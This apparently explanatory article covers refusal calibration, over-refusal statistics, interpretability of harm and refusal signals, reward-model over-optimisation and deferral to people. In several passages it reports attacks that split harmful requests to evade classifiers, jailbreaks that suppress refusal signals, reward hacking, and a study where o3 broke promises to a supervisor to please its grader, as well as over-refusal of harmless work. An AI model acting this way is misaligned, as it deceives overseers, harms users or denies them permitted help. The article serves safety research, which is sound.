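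Chen and colleagues' main test of refusals used one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, though they name both the 20-billion-parameter and the 120-billion-parameter version for this result. Among requests rated 3 out of 5 for severity, the model complied with 6.9% of those with an execution cost of 1, about 1% of those with a cost of 2 to 4, and none with a cost of 5. It was therefore more likely to refuse the threats that people were less likely to carry out, which Chen and colleagues call inverse risk calibration. They also found that harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations mostly had low execution costs, averaging 1.35 and 1.13, while standard safety tests contained more requests with high execution costs.

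The pattern is less clearly a mistake than its name suggests. On a five-point scale, a small difference in score can represent an enormous difference in severity. A scam that would cost its victim $1,000 and has a 50% chance of happening has an expected loss of $500. An attack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected loss of $100,000, so refusing the less likely threat more firmly can be right. Comparing requests with the same severity score reduces this problem, but each score still covers a wide range, and the harder requests within it may also be worse.

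The measure also leaves out how much difference the model's answer makes. Almost anyone can write a threatening message without help, so refusing to write one may prevent very little. By contrast, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, starts with how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools. The company's example is a model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. That would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

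Chen and colleagues make a stronger case by breaking harmful requests into parts that look innocent, which raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to two times. Most of these experiments used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The researchers also tested two dedicated safety classifiers. Qwen3Guard let through 2% of the original requests but every part of 72% of the divided ones. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 5% and 84%.

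This is a failure of estimation, because each part looks harmless by itself. A threshold low enough to catch the parts would also block many ordinary questions. A classifier that judged the parts together would have a better chance of detecting the harm. The study did not test the leading models of late 2026, but a smaller experiment tested whether models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, would help divide harmful requests into parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused at least 92.9% of the time.

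### What figures on over-refusal measure

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. A worse estimate, a lower threshold and a broader definition of harm can each increase it. Anthropic has published several comparisons for its recent models, including a score for Fable 5.2 in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Comparison | Result | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology requests that Fable 5 passed to another model, before and after an update in August 2026 | About 85% fewer | The rules and the classifier |
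| Cybersecurity interventions per coding session, Fable 5.1 against Fable 5's earlier safeguards | About 60% fewer | The classifier, and which tasks Anthropic allows |
| Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test | Fable 5.1: 55.8%; Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | The safeguards |
| Score on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a research test | Fable 5.2: 74.6%; Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | The safeguards |

Anthropic deliberately set a very low threshold when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology requests. It attributes the later improvement to a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from those with dangerous uses. We would need the miss rates to confirm this. If the original classifier flagged 80% of harmless biology requests and 99.9% of harmful ones, an 85% cut in false alarms would leave 12% of harmless requests flagged. If Anthropic had made that cut only by raising the threshold, and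 the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the share of harmful requests caught would have fallen to about 86%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, which suggests a better estimate, but it gives no rate.

Part of the 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions comes from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. That decision changed which requests are permitted and didn't require better risk estimates. Anthropic also says that its safeguards became more precise, but doesn't say how much each change contributed.

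Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so any real gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. Users of the general model lose 5.1 points on the coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. That gap probably understates how often the safeguards step in, because Opus finishes the tasks they intercept and will get some of them right. The 0.7-point gap on the science test is too small to mean much, since the standard error for each model was 3.5 to 4.5 points when Anthropic tested the previous version on the same benchmark.

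Outside pressure can increase over-refusal even when a company's view of the danger hasn't changed. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the technique exposed no unique capability. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and, by its own account, flags more harmless requests in routine coding. Its estimate of the harm stayed low, so the extra refusals reflect a stricter policy.

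Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Eslamimehr sent 84 cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All ten rarely gave harmful help, and they differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests and how well their refusals pointed to safe alternatives. The statistically significant differences all involved OpenAI's two smallest models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A small model may give less useful answers because it is less capable, so a low usefulness score isn't evidence of a low threshold for refusing. AI judges scored the responses, but produced usable results for only 375 of the 794.

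## Do language models keep judging harm and refusing apart internally?

A chatbot that learned to refuse through training has no visible risk score or threshold, but researchers have found that, inside open-weight models, information about whether a request is harmful is partly separate from the signal that leads to a refusal. This separation could let operators adjust how cautious a model is without changing its estimate of harm. It also means a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

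### How researchers find a direction

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

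direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number, and the second carries no information about harm. A new request with activations (4, 7) scores 4 along this direction, closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. The score is not a probability, and it doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes.

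In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that adding a particular direction to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions. They had found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so other researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

### Evidence that the two are partly separate

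Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and a slightly later point after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model wrongly answered had activations like those of other harmful requests at the first position, but like those of rightly answered requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and rightly refused requests at the second. So the first position mostly reflects whether a request is harmful, while the second mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse it.

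The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

They also asked models whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". But when the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", so it seems to push the model towards negative replies whatever the question. That supports the claim that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, but it also means that the "No" about the cake is weak evidence of the model's judgement. Replying to a reader's question about this test, Zhao and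 colleagues accepted that the direction may simply bring out words of refusal, rather than a decision to decline.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test with the harmfulness direction. Steering with that direction reversed 33% of replies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter version that matched steering strength and compared the harmfulness direction with a random one.

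Other evidence suggests that judging harm and refusing develop at different stages of training. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. A simple classifier could already tell harmful from harmless requests using the original models' activations, and post-training did not systematically improve this. But in all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the contribution of one type of component, the MLP, to refusing harmful requests in particular. In six models that reason before answering, information about harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but a strong refusal signal appeared only as the answer began.

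Producing harmful text also seems to be separable from recognising harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced a model's harmful answers by setting about 0.001% or less of its parameters to zero. The model could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two signals are independent, because later layers can combine them. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took the part of each harm category's direction orthogonal to general harmfulness and added it at one layer. The activations in later layers still usually moved towards general harmfulness.

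Park and colleagues also found that the link between judging harm and refusing varies by category. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the part specific to hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. For illegal activity, the figures were 5.1 points and 7.1%. The model behaves as if it had a different action threshold for each category, though no one chose those thresholds.

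### What the refusal signal depends on

If refusal works like a threshold on an estimate of harm, the refusal signal should change when that estimate does. To test which information changes this signal in OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about handling it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other, then measured how far the signals for refusal and moral judgement moved, as a fraction of how far they moved when all the activations were swapped.

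The copied part consisted of directions that carry moral information, starting with one and widening to 16.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The extra moral information kept affecting the judgement but stopped affecting refusal. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a narrow harm signal, and not to most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

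The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the study's measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The experiment also measured internal signals rather than actual refusals, which are rare in OLMo-3. The model refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent.

The other three models gave different results.

| Model | What refusal seems to respond to | Evidence |
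|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly a narrow harm signal | Copying activations, 42 pairs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral information | Copying activations: an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgement |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than the harm signal, but it is unclear how much more | Copying activations, 19 pairs |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainly harm | Correlation only |

These differences matter for adjusting caution from inside a model. Strengthening the refusal signal is like lowering an action threshold only if that signal tracks the estimate of harm. In OLMo-3, the adjustment would act on a narrow cue and leave out most of the model's moral information. In Llama, it may damage the estimate. When Reblitz-Richardson interfered with Llama's refusal direction, the model's accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to about 60%, compared with 75% to 73% in OLMo-3.

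A single control may also do little to reduce needless refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) shows that the scores of harmless requests a model wrongly refused overlapped with the scores of those it answered along the usual refusal direction.

### Separation as a security weakness

The security argument against separation is that an accurate estimate of harm protects nobody if it fails to trigger a refusal. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling; Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) makes this case using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12. They diverge in layers 20 to 28 and are nearly perpendicular by layer 27.

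Chua and colleagues examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. One left the harm signal strong but weakened the refusal signal, one weakened the harm signal, and one weakened both. With the first two, strong signs of harm returned while the model was writing its answer, but too late to stop it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that in two small models, a signal related to the model's persona can keep a refusal computed in earlier layers from reaching the answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognition and refusal for impossible questions, which models answer even though their activations distinguish them from answerable ones.

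HARC trains a small set of added weights so that the harm and refusal signals rise together. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

where each signal is the cosine similarity between the activations and the relevant direction, and m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach m. For a harmless request, the penalty is positive whenever either signal is above zero. The same rule covers the first 32 tokens of the response, so that harm the model registers only while answering can also lead to a refusal. Chua and colleagues applied the penalty where the two directions were most clearly separate, which was mainly layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. Further terms teach the model to refuse harmful requests in words and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

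| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success of four attacks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Needless refusals on XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Needless refusals on CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

In the coupled models, attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Needless refusals also fell, except for a small rise on one of Llama's two tests. A lower refusal threshold alone would have increased needless refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data looks more like a lower threshold, since it cut attack success on Llama to 15.7% but raised needless refusals on XSTest to 23.9%. The coupled models therefore seem to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not merely stricter.

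HARC did much less against the attack that weakened both signals. The attack's success rate fell from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and this attack left little of that signal to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who design their prompts around HARC, and they found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo it.

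### Does coupling remove the split?

A risk estimate can be separate from the action threshold even when the action depends on the estimate. The children's service and the security tool each refuse whenever the score passes their own threshold. If a model's internal estimate of harm is high but it answers because of an odd phrase, the link from estimate to action has failed, which is different from having a more lenient threshold. Coupling refusal to the estimate can repair that link while keeping the estimate and the threshold separate.

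HARC does more than repair the link, however. It trains the harm and refusal signals on the same labels, harmful or harmless, so the people who label the data also decide how cautious the model will be. An operator who wants a different level of caution has to retrain the model. Training also raises the harm signal for examples labeled harmful and lowers it for those labeled harmless. The malware question with a 5% risk has to get one label or the other, so the signal may lose the intermediate values that would let two services treat the question differently. After training, the harm and refusal directions are much more similar in the affected layers, which makes it harder for a model to register a risk and deliberately answer anyway.

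Sentinel, a system built by Weng and colleagues, instead keeps the harm and refusal signals separate. It uses them to predict whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, then adds a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both where needed. Across eight models, its average error was 30.3% with both signals, 38.1% with the harm signal alone and 35.0% with the refusal signal alone. The error is high partly because the test concentrated on requests that had already caused mistakes. With Sentinel, the models still refused 55.7% of the harmless requests chosen because they had been refused before.

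Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses only the harm signal. It correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. An engineer could put an adjustable threshold on such a detector. It could also catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, which is a reason not to merge the harm and refusal signals completely. If the signals are coupled, an attacker has to suppress both, which is harder, but a successful attack could get past both the model and the detector.

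### What small open models can show

These experiments require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers run them on open models, mostly with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They can show that a model may register harm without refusing, and that training can strengthen the connection between registering harm and refusing. Some of the results hold across model sizes. Weng and colleagues' 18 pairs range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and HARC cut the success rate of the hardest attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 68.8% to 24.2%.

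These results don't show how a frontier system separates judging harm from refusing. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Reblitz-Richardson's study already differ in what triggers refusal, so they give little basis for predicting how a much larger model with different training would behave. Frontier systems may also reason at length, give partial answers and rely on external classifiers, so the whole system may not fail when something inside the model does. Their developers have the access to repeat these tests, and could start by checking whether the harm signal is still present when the model fails to refuse a harmful request.

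The experiments also don't show that a model contains an estimate precise enough for a threshold of 2% or 20%. They mostly compare clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones. Before using an internal harm signal as a probability, an engineer would have to calibrate it on realistic requests, including ambiguous ones.

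## How hard should a system optimise a reward model's score?

A reward model predicts how good people would judge an output to be. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Like a harm classifier, it is an estimator, but systems use the two differently. A filter compares the classifier's score for each request with a threshold, while a system that optimises a reward model's score searches for responses that score well. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find responses that the reward model overrates. If it searches too hard, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. The strength of optimisation therefore serves the same purpose as the action threshold, because it determines how far the system relies on the estimate.

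### Four ways to limit optimisation

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. A system draws n responses from a base model and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 the reward model has no effect, and its influence grows with n.

Researchers measure how far such a system has moved from the base model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the system gives, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier the system is to give it than the base model, then average the results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the divergence for best-of-n as

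log n − (n − 1)/n

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. For n = 16 it is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats. Once n is large, drawing ten times as many responses adds about 2.3 nats.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself, so that it gives high-scoring responses more often. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, so that training maximises

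average score − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the base. They can also stop training early. A fourth control, a penalty for uncertainty, lowers the score of any response that the reward model may be misjudging. Engineers can adjust all four without retraining the reward model.

### Why selection spoils the estimate

Suppose a response's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response that scores 4 probably owes part of its score to luck. Its expected true value is

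4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

where the fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score. For the best of 16 responses, the average score is about 2.5 and the average true value about 1.25.

An engineer who knows how large the errors are can halve every score to make the scores right on average again. Halving doesn't change the order of the responses, so the system picks the same one, and drawing more responses still improves the result. Errors like these make a system overconfident but give it no reason to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues point out that such errors can't explain why true quality eventually falls.

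Rare but very large errors in a reward model can mislead a system that optimises hard for its score. Suppose a reward model scores most responses exactly right, but one response in 1,000 contains something that wrongly adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its score. On average, these overscored responses are no better or worse than the others.

| Responses drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking a faulty response | Average true value of the response picked |
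|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Searching over 10,000 responses removes the entire gain. A test on randomly chosen responses would hardly reveal the problem, because the reward model is exactly right 99.9% of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result. When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the base model and being no more useful. Suppose the base model gives some absurd response once in a million times, and the reward model gives it 1,000 points. A model that gives this response 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points. A KL penalty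 does little to prevent this, because the model moves only about 0.08 nats from the base, less than a twentieth of the divergence of best-of-16.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty improves the model. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although they are probably not independent of true value. The theorem shows that the useless high-scoring models exist, but not that training will find them.

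### Where the peak lies

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of responses, used those judgements to train smaller reward models, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which served as the true reward, rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

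true reward = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The peak is at d = a/2b, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 16 responses, the gain would be gone at about 4,200.

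Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and needed much more divergence for the same improvement, so the two methods need different limits on divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

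Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain over the base model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many responses in best-of-n.

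To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward rose in line with the square root of log M, which explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across ten settings. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. They located each peak using the 70-billion-parameter model, but a developer would need fresh human judgements to find it.

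Stopping when quality peaks requires a measure other than the reward model's score, which may still be rising. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes halting training runs based on their scores on separate tests. In simulations, 98% of the runs this method flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs.

### Pessimism about uncertain scores

In best-of-n, drawing more responses makes the system more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to pick one that the reward model overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose inference-time pessimism, a method that controls caution separately from the number of responses, through a setting called β. The system draws a pool of responses and calculates a cut-off score. It never picks a response below the cut-off. Above it, the chance of picking a response is proportional to how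 far its score exceeds the cut-off. The system chooses the cut-off so that this excess, counted as zero for responses below it, averages β across the pool.

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 0.25, the cut-off is 3, so the system always picks the top response, as best-of-4 would. With β = 1, the cut-off is about 1.67, and the system picks the top response 58% of the time, the second 33% and the third 8%. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the method's quality never falls below a certain level, however many responses the system draws.

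They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 responses. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
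| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

Pessimism prevented the weakest reward model from doing harm, but switching to a better reward model helped much more. The comparison's setup favours pessimism, because it uses the best β in each case and a fixed, very large n. On the study's other tests, many differences were not statistically significant.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty for each response. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A new response that produces a large error is probably unfamiliar, so the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the response's score. They trained this network only on GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets, choosing from 512 responses by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

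| Test | Accuracy using the reward model alone | Using the reward model and the penalty | Using the penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer responses, so the penalty did more than undo the damage from over-optimisation. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, but that answer had also ignored the required format.

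### Separate limits on cost and on optimisation

A reward model that learns from overall preferences mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so engineers can't adjust one against the other. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that separates them. People compare responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. The two sets of comparisons produce a reward model and a cost model. Training then maximises average reward while trying to keep average cost at or below a limit d. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, it does this by maximising the average of

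reward − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusting the weight λ as training goes on. Suppose a more helpful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, while a safer answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. Training favours the more helpful answer when λ is below 0.5 and the safer one when it is above.

Safe RLHF's cost limit is an explicit choice of caution, but it applies only to the average cost. A model meets a limit of 0.1 if 99 out of 100 answers have no cost and the other has a cost of 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and develops a version that meets it with high probability. Another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

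In Safe RLHF, a developer who wants a different limit can keep the reward and cost models but must retrain the chatbot. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and makes the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot writes its answer. With either method, the cost model can be wrong, and a system that maximises reward within a cost limit will favour responses whose cost the model underestimates.

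Quantilizers limit optimisation without needing an estimate of the harm an action might do. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people ordinarily take. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

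A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from anything the score leaves out is at most 1/q times its base level. For the reward model that 1 in 1,000 responses can fool, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a faulty response 10% of the time. The responses it picks have an average true value of about 2.4 however large the pool, whereas best-of-10,000 gains nothing. But how much safety the bound gives depends on the base distribution. With the same q, the chance of a catastrophe could rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, which may still be too high. A quantilizer will also rarely find an excellent action that people almost never take.

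*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limiting capability. It describes conditions under which a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes, even though random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, writing a safe goal would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability to the right degree avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

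### Training that teaches a model to side with its grader

Training against a score can also change what a model aims for. The score comes from a grader, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to do what they want behaves exactly like one that aims to do whatever the grader rewards.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's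 o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Other tests covered matters of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, a version that had learned to cheat on its coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

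The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on some evaluations. The tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Even so, Højmark and colleagues give a reason to distrust high scores from a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. If the model has learned to do what its grader rewards, it will score well whether or not it would behave well when ungraded.

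### When to adjust the control and when to retrain the reward model

A fixed reward model with an adjustable control is enough when the system is choosing among the kinds of responses that the reward model judges well. The clearest case is best-of-n sampling from a fixed base model. Changing n doesn't change the kinds of responses the base model produces, so the engineer can have people judge the winning responses at several values of n and keep n below the value where quality peaks. A service that can tolerate more risk can use a larger n with the same reward model.

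During reinforcement learning, the model's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't fix the reward model itself. Some recent large training runs leave the penalty out, because a model may have to move far from its base to reason better. Once it has moved far enough, developers need to collect human comparisons of its new responses and retrain the reward model on them. They also need to retrain the reward model if it ranks ordinary responses badly, as it did on BIG-Bench Hard, or if a search finds poor responses with enormous scores.

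A retrained reward model still needs a limit on optimisation, because even an improved reward fails under extreme optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends combining retraining with a limit. But if the system has learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly, a better reward model may only teach it what the new grader scores highly. Developers would then have to change how they train the system, and test it in settings it doesn't treat as graded.

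## When should a system hand a decision to a person?

A system that is unsure about a decision can abstain, or it can defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. Someone has to choose how unsure the system must be before it does either. In 1970 C. K. Chow published the basic rule, for machines that recognise patterns.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 unit, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has a probability q of being right, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − q. The system should therefore abstain when

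1 − q > c

or, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) puts it, when no answer's probability is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a filter allows a request if it estimates a risk below 20%, blocks it above 80%, and abstains in between. The band narrows as abstaining becomes more expensive. It vanishes at c = 0.5, because the better of two answers is never wrong more than half the time.

The band of risk estimates that should go to a reviewer shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. For the security tool, a miss is a loss of 4 units and a false alarm is a loss of 1. If a review is a loss of 0.3 units and always gives the right answer, the tool should answer when the estimated risk is below 7.5%, refuse when it is above 70%, and ask a reviewer in between.

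*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to know which side of each cut-off a case falls on, as with any fixed threshold.

### When the person is worse at the hard cases

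Chow's rule looks only at the machine's chance of error. But the person may also be wrong, and more often on some cases than on others. If errors cost 1 unit, a system should hand over a case when

machine's chance of error > person's chance of error + cost of asking

Suppose a filter handles 500 plainly worded requests and 500 that contain deliberately obscured code. It misjudges 10% of the plain requests and 30% of the obscured ones. A reviewer misjudges 2% of the plain requests but 45% of the obscured ones, because the code is hard for people to read. Each review adds a loss of 0.05 units.

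| Who decides | Errors | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter decides everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The reviewer decides everything | 235 | 1,000 | 285 |
| The reviewer gets the cases the filter finds hard | 275 | 500 | 300 |
| The reviewer gets the cases the reviewer is better at | 160 | 500 | 185 |

Chow's rule with c = 0.2 sends the obscured code to the reviewer, which is the worst of the four policies. The best policy instead hands over the requests the filter is more confident about, because those are the ones where the reviewer helps.

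### Learning to defer

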